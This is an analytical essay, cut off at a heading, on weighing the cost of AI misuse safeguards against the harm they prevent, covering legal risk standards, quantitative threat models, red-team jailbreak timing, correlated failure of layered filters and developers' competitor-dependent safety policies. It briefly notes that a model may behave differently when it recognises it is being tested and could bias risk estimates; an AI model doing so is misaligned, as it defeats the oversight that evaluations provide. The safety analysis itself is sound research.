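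On that reading, the developer must buy both filter B and a filter that costs $2bn and prevents $1 of loss. The organisations that certify devices said they were unsure when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

The current device regulation, from 2017, defines the phrase less strictly. Manufacturers must reduce risk as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Guidance on the standard gives the example of an electrosurgical tool. Turning its power down below its working level would reduce some risks but make the tool worse overall, so the manufacturer need not do it. By the same reasoning, a developer could leave out filter B if users lost more from blocked answers than they gained in safety, but not because of the computing bill. Filter B prevents $10m of harm and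 blocks answers worth $8m, so the developer would have to include it.

### No worse than the existing system

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as an equivalent existing one. The word "overall" lets engineers accept more risk from one hazard if they reduce another by enough. Under this test, they don't weigh safety against cost or consider whether cheap improvements could make the new system safer than the old one.

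Under GAMAB, whether the developer needs filter B depends on the previous model's risk. With filter A alone, the new model has a 0.6% annual chance of causing the catastrophe. If the previous model's chance was 0.55%, the developer needs B or some other safeguard, but if it was 0.7%, A is enough, even if a further improvement would cost almost nothing. Railways have long accident records to compare, but nobody has such a record for catastrophes caused by AI models.

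When an AI system replaces people, those people are the obvious "existing system" to compare it with. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to compare error rates alone, since a system that makes half as many mistakes can still be more dangerous if it makes them everywhere at once. But GAMAB is a comparison of total risk, so an analyst could include that danger.

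### The European AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act borrowed the phrase "as far as possible" from medical device law. Article 9 applied it to "high-risk" systems, such as those that influence who gets a job or a school place. The draft left out the device regulation's definition of the phrase, which refers to benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this made the requirement unworkable, because a company can always add one more measure. They expected companies to fall back on the "state of the art", which could mean either the best that technology allows or ordinary industry practice. They thought this would leave decisions about public risk to technical standards bodies and large technology companies. Their example was Google, which had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted from AI to keep up with OpenAI.

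They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and let companies weigh a measure against a system's benefits. They argue mainly that companies will consider cost even if the law forbids it, and that allowing it makes them explain the trade-off instead of hiding it. They concede that the strict wording has some value as a signal that regulators won't tolerate recklessness, and that companies have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They would therefore have companies resolve doubts in favour of caution, and they suggest ALARP as a compromise.

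The history of device regulation supports the argument against reading "as far as possible" literally. The argument that a reasonableness standard would make companies more honest is weaker, because a company can also slant an open cost-benefit analysis, though such an analysis at least gives a regulator figures to check.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, has elements of both approaches. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, which was the Parliament's phrase. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", without the Parliament's word "reasonably". Filter B is technically feasible, so on a strict reading Article 9 requires it. But the article covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and it calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures.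 A provider could cite both phrases to argue that a filter that costs twice its benefit isn't necessary.

Frontier models mostly fall under a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers that follow the voluntary Code of Practice for these models define measurable risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and justify how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code sets no disproportion factor and no numerical limit on risk. Whether a developer needs filter B therefore depends largely on its own criteria, which European regulators can challenge.

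### State laws in America

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and publish information about new models when they release them. It also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't impose a general duty to take reasonable care or set a maximum level of risk. A developer has to run filter B only if it promised to in its framework. This rewards vague promises to some extent, though publication lets customers, investors and journalists compare developers' promises.

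*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. Legislators may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Senate Bill 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. The report considers this insufficient in the long run and recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

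New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban would have let regulators apply something like a negligence test before any harm occurred. Later amendments dropped it and made the law, which takes effect in January 2027, similar to California's. Illinois followed the same model of disclosure and verification in Senate Bill 315. Under such a law, an outside auditor can determine whether a developer ran the safeguards it promised, but has no statutory standard for deciding whether it promised enough.

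A victim in these states could still sue for negligence. The published frameworks might help, because they record which risks a developer knew about and which measures it considered.

### Who has to prove it

When evidence is scarce, the burden of proof can matter more than the test itself. This could happen if experts agree that filter B costs $20m but can say only that its benefit is between $2m and $30m.

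| Test | Who must prove what | Result for filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The claimant must show that the benefit exceeds $20m | The claimant fails |
| Reasonable alternative design | The claimant must show that a model with B is a reasonable alternative | The claimant probably fails |
| ALARP, factor of 3 | The developer must show that the benefit is below about $6.7m | The developer fails and needs B |
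| "As far as possible", read literally | The manufacturer must show that no further reduction is possible | The developer needs B |
| GAMAB | The developer must show that the new model is at least as safe as the old one | Depends on the evidence about both models |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The state must show that the developer broke its framework or a reporting duty | B matters only if the developer promised it |

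Nobody can make the developer pay for leaving out B under negligence law, although B's benefit may well be above $20m. ALARP does require the developer to buy B, even though the benefit may be as low as $2m. The developer would still have to buy it if the factor were 1 instead of 3, because it couldn't show that the benefit was below $20m either.

Britain deliberately placed this burden on companies. Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires a defendant to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A member of Parliament asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution in criminal cases. The minister refused, according to Hansard (1975), because defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of their legal duty. This reasoning fits AI developers well, because they have the test results and know which safeguards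 they rejected, while a victim would struggle to obtain this information. However, a developer may have to buy useless safeguards because nobody can prove that they are useless.

The European AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that their systems comply before selling them. Most providers do this assessment themselves, so an outsider may never check the evidence.

### Who may decide what risk is acceptable

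Every test requires someone to choose a number, such as a disproportion factor or an upper limit on risk, or to make a judgment in its place. Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over this choice. They distinguish measuring a risk from deciding how much of it society will bear. Here they draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but the objection also applies to a safety framework in which the developer sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them.

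Britain's nuclear industry offers a precedent for consulting the public about tolerable risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. "The opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk," he wrote. When HSE later extended the approach beyond nuclear power in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, it held a public consultation and received over 150 responses.

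This was hardly a national debate, and officials proposed the disproportion factors, so Khlaaf and West somewhat overstate the contrast between democratic standards for nuclear power and private ones for AI. But HSE was not selling reactors, and it published its figures for others to criticize. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make a related complaint that members of technical standards bodies come mostly from the technology industry and have little experience with human rights. They quote the European Commission's view that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility".

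The usual reply is that developers understand their models better than any official does. That is a good reason to let them estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk and what it costs. But knowledge of AI doesn't tell anyone whether a developer should spend up to one, three or ten times a safeguard's expected benefit to protect the public, so it doesn't justify letting developers choose the disproportion factor. A regulator could set the factor and leave the estimates to the developer, but the developer would then have a reason to skew them. At a factor of 3, it could avoid buying filter B by reporting a benefit of $6m instead of $10m, so someone outside the company would have to be able to check the figure.

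## How is the risk reduction from a safeguard estimated?

No one can check a developer's claim that filter B prevents $10m of harm a year without knowing where the figure came from. Most safety frameworks don't produce such figures. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that a developer that measures capabilities but not risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk. To find out, an analyst has to estimate the risk with and without the safeguard, and both estimates depend on an account of how the harm would happen.

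### Breaking a threat into stages

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, the steps that lead to it, and where a safeguard acts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. If an attacker has to complete every step, the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the steps before it.

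In the opening example, filter A lowered the annual chance of a $10bn loss from 1.0% to 0.6%. The threat model below uses invented numbers to show how those figures could be estimated.

| Stage | Without filter A | With filter A |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 20 |
| Attacker gets a workable plan | 25% | 15% |
| Attacker carries it out | 10% | 10% |
| Existing defences fail | 2% | 2% |
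| Expected successes per year | 0.010 | 0.006 |

The filter acts only when the attacker is looking for a plan. It cuts the attacker's chance of success at that stage by 40%, which cuts the whole risk by 40% whatever the chances at the other stages. But the value of that reduction depends on the other stages. If existing defences failed 0.2% of the time instead of 2%, the filter would prevent $4m of expected loss instead of $40m and wouldn't be worth its $20m cost. An analyst who has tested a filter thoroughly can still misjudge its value by a factor of ten by getting the chance wrong at a stage that has nothing to do with AI.

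Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a stage. Suppose textbooks and other AI models would give an attacker a workable plan 7.5% of the time, and the developer's unfiltered model would independently do so 18.9% of the time. The chance that at least one source provides a workable plan is 1 − (0.925 × 0.811), or 25%. To reduce this to 15%, filter A has to cut the chance from the developer's model from 18.9% to 8.1%, a fall of 57%. Someone who tested only the filter would measure that 57% and overstate the fall in risk, which is 40% (from 25% to 15%). Even a perfect filter would leave the 7.5% chance from other sources, and with it a 0.3% annual chance of the loss.

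How finely to divide a threat into steps is a matter of judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of a model's abilities. But a detailed chain leaves out routes that its designers didn't think of. Experts may also imagine a different method of attack at each step, so that their combined estimates describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

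The evidence is often poorest at the stage where the safeguard acts. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from a published estimate of total damage of about $500bn a year, with a range from $100bn to $1tn. They multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases its AI model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the weights. They chose these values themselves, as illustrations. They acknowledge that their sources are weakest on how well release conditions work, which is what someone deciding whether to restrict access most needs to know.

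### Measuring the time a safeguard adds

Filters often reduce misuse because getting around them takes time, and some attackers give up. The uplift model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* converts that time into a change in risk. It covers novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The analyst estimates how long causing the harm takes with and without the AI model, how much time the safeguards add back, and how many people would spend that long trying.

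Suppose 1,000 novices make an attempt each year, and one in 10,000 of those who put in the necessary time succeeds. Again, each success causes a $10bn loss.

| Situation | Time needed | Novices who would spend that long | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 24 months | 30 | $30m |
| Model without filter A | 6 months | 100 | $100m |
| Model with filter A | 12 months | 60 | $60m |

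Filter A adds six months, 40 people drop out, and the expected loss falls by $40m.

In the paper's general version, the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who has invested time t. Safeguards change only p(t). Someone who has made a given number of requests has the same chance of success with or without them, but takes longer to get there.

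The developer measures the extra time with a red team, a group of people paid to get around the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member takes to get useful answers to them. If an attempt needs 120 requests and the team spends an average of a day and a half getting each one past filter A, the filter adds 180 days. The developer can test account bans separately. The main team keeps its accounts but adds a time penalty whenever the system would have banned one, and a second team sets the penalty by trying to get new accounts and seeing how long it takes.

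The benefit of a filter depends as much on how patient attackers are as on the delay it adds, and the red team can't measure patience. If 95 of the 100 novices who would spend six months would also spend twelve, filter A still adds six months but prevents only $5m of expected loss. The paper takes its figures for patience from surveys of experts. A developer could therefore spend a lot on measuring the delay precisely without learning whether the filter is worth buying.

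The delay can also disappear suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any request past the safeguards. After release, far more people look for weaknesses than any red team could employ. In the paper's plan, the developer therefore keeps testing after release and fixes problems within a month, or restricts access if it can't. In the paper's example simulation, risk took three months to cross the developer's limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because misuse attempts take time. A month is enough in that case, but not for harms that need only a few requests.

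The paper calls this a "toy model" and says that some of its six assumptions are false, though developers can make all of them cautious. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, so an easier route to harm doesn't lead more people to try. Another is that AI affects the risk only by saving time.

Cautious inputs suit the paper's purpose, which is to show that the remaining risk is low, but they can distort a decision about whether to buy a safeguard. Suppose the developer cautiously assumes that filter A adds only three months to the time a novice needs, and 80 novices would spend the resulting nine months. The expected loss with the filter is then $80m, so the filter appears to prevent $20m, exactly what it costs. Caution about the remaining risk has halved the filter's apparent benefit, while caution about the unfiltered model's risk would exaggerate that benefit. A cost-benefit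 test needs the developer's best estimates, even if the decision to release the model relies on cautious ones.

### Asking experts and simulating the result

Murray, Barrett and colleagues developed a more general method at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Analysts choose representative scenarios, divide each into parts, and use past incidents and statistics to estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of what an AI model can do, ask experts how a model with those abilities would change each part, and combine the answers in a simulation.

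The indicators are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts questions such as "If this is the hardest task that a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to develop a certain kind of malware?" The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty, and the analysts fill in the values between them. When a new model comes out, the analysts can estimate its risk from its benchmark scores without interviewing the experts again.

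The researchers collect estimates using a variant of the Delphi method. Each expert first makes estimates alone, then discusses the reasoning behind them with the group, then gives a second set. For every quantity, the expert states a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts don't have to agree, because the analysts combine the final answers mathematically. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the threat.

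A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the annual damage. Thousands of runs give a spread of results, which can be summarised in a statement such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1bn".

To evaluate a safeguard, the analyst would calculate the damage with and without it in each run and take the difference. This is better than comparing the overall range of damage with the safeguard to the range without it. Suppose one expert expects 10 attempts a year and another expects 40. Their estimates of total damage differ by a factor of four, so the ranges with and without filter A overlap heavily, but both experts may agree that the filter cuts the damage by 40%. If the benefit averages $40m over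 10,000 runs and exceeds the filter's $20m cost in 7,000 of them, filter A passes the basic test, with a 30% chance that it is worth less than it costs.

Published studies estimate how much AI helps attackers, but they mostly leave out safeguards. The clearest example is *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025). They asked experts about one step in an attack on a large American company: creating and deploying the malware. The chance of success was 25% without AI. The experts put it at 30 to 35% with the models of that time and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve every task in the Cybench benchmark. The experts were told to assume that the attacker already had access to the model's abilities. A filter changes the chance of getting that access, which the pilot didn't estimate.

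A red team could estimate the share of attackers that a filter keeps from getting a model's help. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 25% without the model and 35% with it, and the filter keeps 70% of attackers from getting any help. The overall chance of success is then 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 35%, or 28%, so the filter removes seven of the ten percentage points that the model added.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the full method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine experts provided estimates for one kind, and language models simulating experts did so for all nine. The results suggest that the best AI systems of the time increased the risk for seven of the nine. More attackers, more attempts, higher odds of success and greater damage all contributed, and no single factor dominated. If that's right, a calculation based only on the odds of success will undervalue a filter that also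 discourages people from trying. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, so the study is more useful for choosing which factors to include than for estimating the value of any safeguard.

### What experts think of laws and policies

Laws are harder to fit into a chain of stages because they work by changing what developers do. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), by researchers at the RAND Corporation, uses a Delphi study to compare 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 experts in the United States judged how desirable and feasible the measures were.

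The experts weren't optimistic about most of the measures, and they became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

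These ratings don't show how much any measure would lower the chance of a catastrophe, because a measure can rank low either because it wouldn't work or because Congress wouldn't pass it. Suppose a mandatory audit would prevent $100m of expected loss but has a 10% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary standard would prevent $20m and has a 90% chance of adoption. A campaigner choosing where to spend effort might prefer the standard, since multiplying by the chance of adoption gives $18m for the standard and $10m for the audit. A legislator with the deciding vote on the audit should use the $100m. Estimates of feasibility also go out of date quickly. The experts answered before California passed Senate Bill 53, for instance.

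### Safeguards in layers

The value of a second filter depends on how well it stops the attempts that the first one misses. Suppose 100 attempts reach a filter that stops 90 of them. If a second filter stops 90% of the remaining ten, one attempt gets through. If the second filter has the same weaknesses as the first and stops only 40% of the ten, six get through. In both cases, the second filter could stop 90% of attempts when tested on its own.

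Multiplying the layers' miss rates (here 10% × 10% = 1%) is correct only if the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes a defence for government chatbots whose four layers miss an estimated 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of attacks. Multiplying these rates gives 0.045%, but the paper warns that an attack that evades one of the layers that analyse meaning may evade the others too. In the worst case, every attack that gets past the strongest layer also gets past the other three, so 5% of attacks get through, more than 100 times the 0.045% estimate.

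Filters can fail together even without a shared design flaw, if some attempts are harder to catch than others. Suppose 83 of the 100 attempts are clumsy, and either filter would stop all of them. The other 17 are skilful, and each filter has an independent 40% chance of stopping each one. Each filter alone stops about 90 of the 100 attempts, but together they still let about six through, because only skilful attempts reach the second filter. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of seven stacked defences in which failures were also positively correlated, and more attacks got through than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict.

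Whether a second filter shares the first one's weaknesses can decide whether it is worth buying. Suppose the unguarded model causes $100m of expected loss, spread evenly over the attempts, and the first filter reduces this to $10m. An independent second filter would prevent $9m of the remaining loss, while one with the same weaknesses would prevent $4m. If a second filter costs $5m, only the independent one is worth buying.

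But the loss may not be spread evenly across attempts. If only the 17 skilful attempts could do damage, the first filter leaves $60m of expected loss and the second reduces it to $36m. Together the filters stop 94% of attempts but remove only 64% of the risk. The second filter is worth $24m, far more than we would estimate by counting blocked attempts. Tests should therefore use the kind of attacker who could cause the loss.

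The direct way to estimate what an added safeguard contributes is to test the whole system with and without it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) did this for biology assistants, adding a safeguard to a model that already had its provider's protections. Two of the resulting systems seemed to treat harmful and harmless requests differently, as they should. But the added safeguard changed the results by only −4.3 points in one and 0.0 in the other, so the difference came from the provider's protections. A company that tested only the finished system could easily have paid for a safeguard that did almost nothing.

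The same problem arises with methods for making AI systems themselves behave safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours combining several techniques, since no single one guarantees enough safety, but the benefit depends on how much their failure modes overlap. A second layer is more likely to add protection if it works differently from the first. For example, an identity check doesn't depend on how a request is worded, so wording that gets past a filter won't get past the check.

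### How far to trust the numbers

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and other difficulties. Validating a risk model requires comparing it with the very outcomes it is meant to help avoid. Near misses might serve as a substitute, but few people document them well. The baseline risk from attacks made without AI is also getting harder to measure, because attackers now use AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

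Researchers can still check parts of a risk model. In a controlled trial, some participants attempt a task with an AI model and others without, and the difference in their results can confirm or contradict the estimate for one stage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also tested whether expert review catches mistakes. They falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch gross errors in estimates of attacks without AI, for which there is some history. But the test involved only one expert, and it provides little evidence about estimates for AI models that don't exist yet.

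Test results may not carry over to real use. The workshop's participants thought benchmarks were better at showing that a capability exists than at showing how likely anyone is to use it or what the effect would be. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Murray and colleagues warn that if tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities, every scenario that relies on those tests will understate the risk. Red teams may also miss what real attackers would try.

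Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Suppose a future AI model is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak model gives attackers a 10% chance of passing each of two stages, and a strong one gives them a 30% chance. An analyst who averages these chances gets 20% for each stage, and multiplies the two stages to get 4%. But the chance of passing both stages is 1% with the weak model and 9% with the strong one, which averages 5%. The analyst has understated the risk by a fifth, and the error grows with more stages. Correcting it takes more estimates, because ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be related.

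Experts disagree a lot, even when given the same evidence. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the two panels in the malware pilot gave estimates that differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. That gap was larger than the effect they were trying to measure, since the models of the time added only 5 to 10 points to the 25% baseline. Only seven people answered every question in the pilot, and the researchers dropped two participants who had misunderstood it. In the larger cyber study, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

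Because experts are scarce and expensive, several researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave panels of simulated experts the published results of various AI agents on security benchmarks and asked them to predict a missing score. The predictions of the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5 points, less than the two human panels differed from each other. The simulated experts did worse on open-ended counts and on predictions far from known cases, which are common in estimates of catastrophe.

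They were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true benchmark score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Discussion reduced the average difference between simulated experts running on the same language model from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the difference between experts running on different models barely changed, from 4.8 points to 4.4. Simulated experts running on one model share the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first round of answers and at disagreement between models instead. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since AI systems would be helping to judge how dangerous AI systems are. As models become more capable, they may recognise such an exercise and give biased answers.

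Two risk models may give estimates of total damage that differ by a factor of ten and still both show that safeguard A reduces it more than B, and B more than C. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement can matter more than an accurate total. A developer that has already set a budget needs only this ranking to choose between measures of similar cost. But it can't decide from the ranking alone whether to spend the money at all, because even the best of the three safeguards may cost more than the harm it prevents.

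The workshop's participants also noted that many risk models give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Suppose an analyst models three scenarios and estimates that filter A prevents $25m of expected loss in them. If those estimates are sound, the filter is worth its $20m cost, provided that it doesn't make any of the missing scenarios worse. If it prevented only $12m of expected loss in the three scenarios, the developer would have to check whether it could plausibly prevent another $8m in the missing ones before concluding that it was a waste of money.

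## Compared with what should the reduction be measured?

Attackers blocked by a filter may give up, go back to textbooks or try another company's model. The better their alternative, the less harm the filter prevents. An estimate of risk reduction therefore needs a baseline to measure the change against.

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), list baselines that people use for frontier models: a world in which attackers have no AI, the models available at a fixed date such as 2023, the developer's own previous model, or competitors' models. Britain's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier one, which resembles the GAMAB comparison of a new railway with an old one.

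Whether filter A is worth its $20m a year can depend on what the reduction is measured against. As in the uplift model, suppose the annual chance of a $10bn loss is 1.0% if attackers can use the unfiltered model and 0.3% if they have no AI. The filter keeps four in seven attackers from getting the model's help, and those attackers turn to their best alternative.

| Best alternative for blocked attackers | Annual chance of the loss if all attackers used it | Annual chance with filter A | Filter A's yearly benefit |
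|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.30% | 0.60% | $40m |
| The best models of 2023 | 0.37% | 0.64% | $36m |
| The developer's previous model, unfiltered | 0.65% | 0.80% | $20m |
| A competitor's equally capable, unfiltered model | 1.00% | 1.00% | $0 |

The filter is the same in every row, but its benefit falls when blocked attackers have a better alternative. Subtracting a different baseline from the totals wouldn't change that benefit, as the opening example showed. To decide whether to buy the filter, the developer should use the alternative that attackers actually have. If that is a competitor's unfiltered model, a comparison with 2023 would make a useless filter look worth $36m. The previous model matters only while people can still use it, and those who have downloaded its weights can keep using it after the developer removes it from its own servers.

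### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating what a model adds to existing risk. They designed it for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and based it on threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model.
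2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats and reached opposite conclusions. For one, the use of AI to find security flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, but so did defenders, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models for it.

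The other threat was fake sexual images of real people. People had long made these with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 using older techniques. But users could adapt open models to depict a particular person, and anyone could then make such images without skill. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk here. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can stop people from having them. It is more feasible to limit the distribution of the images and of models adapted to make them. The fifth step can therefore show where a safeguard would do the most good, which may not be with the model's developer.

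In their 2024 verdict on software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance wouldn't shift dramatically as models improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance, given the right tools and access. Astra isn't an open model, so it doesn't contradict their finding, but an analyst today would have to redo the estimate.

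Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that those studies aren't necessarily wrong, but they can't, on their own, show that open models increase the risk. By the same reasoning, an incomplete study can't show that the marginal risk is low.

The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, and it leaves out what people lose if the developer holds the model back. It covers only threats that somebody has thought of. It can show that developers and social media platforms need to act together, but it can't make them do so. For the basic test, the six steps help to estimate p₀ − p₁ but not C.

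Some developers would use marginal risk to decide how much safety work a model needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below that level. But a fair comparison has to use what the open model can do after skilled people have removed its safeguards and trained it further. A model that looks a year behind at release may be less than a year behind after those changes.

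### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared their models with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Developer | Policy as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
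| Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model" |
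| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Taken literally, Meta's definition has the odd consequence that if two developers had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because the catastrophe could still occur using the other one.

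OpenAI set four conditions for using its clause. It would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains this clause. OpenAI still applied the framework to Astra the following month.

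Anthropic has changed its policy more. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and in consultation with governments. It adopted the broader clause in October 2024, then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company no longer promises to bring its models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers do. It lists safeguards it plans to maintain regardless, such as filters against help with known chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow them alone.

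Anthropic can still argue that its own models add little to a risk that is already high. If it does, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', explain how this affected its decision, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

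Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on what its competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures match theirs.

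Doubt about competitors' safeguards has opposite effects under these two promises. Under OpenAI's clause, its safeguards stay in place unless it can confirm that a competitor's are weaker. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so without that evidence it is free to go ahead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

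Anthropic's reason for the change is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

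The problem Anthropic describes is real. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and attackers will use either. With no filters, the annual chance of the loss is 1.0%. If only one developer runs a filter, every attacker it blocks switches to the other's model, and the chance is still 1.0%. If both run filters that stop the same attackers, the chance falls to 0.6%. Neither developer can reduce the risk alone, so each could reasonably turn down a filter that cost almost nothing. Together, the filters prevent $40m of expected loss. They break even at $20m each, but at $10m each, a rule requiring both filters would leave society $20m better off.

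### How much misuse moves elsewhere

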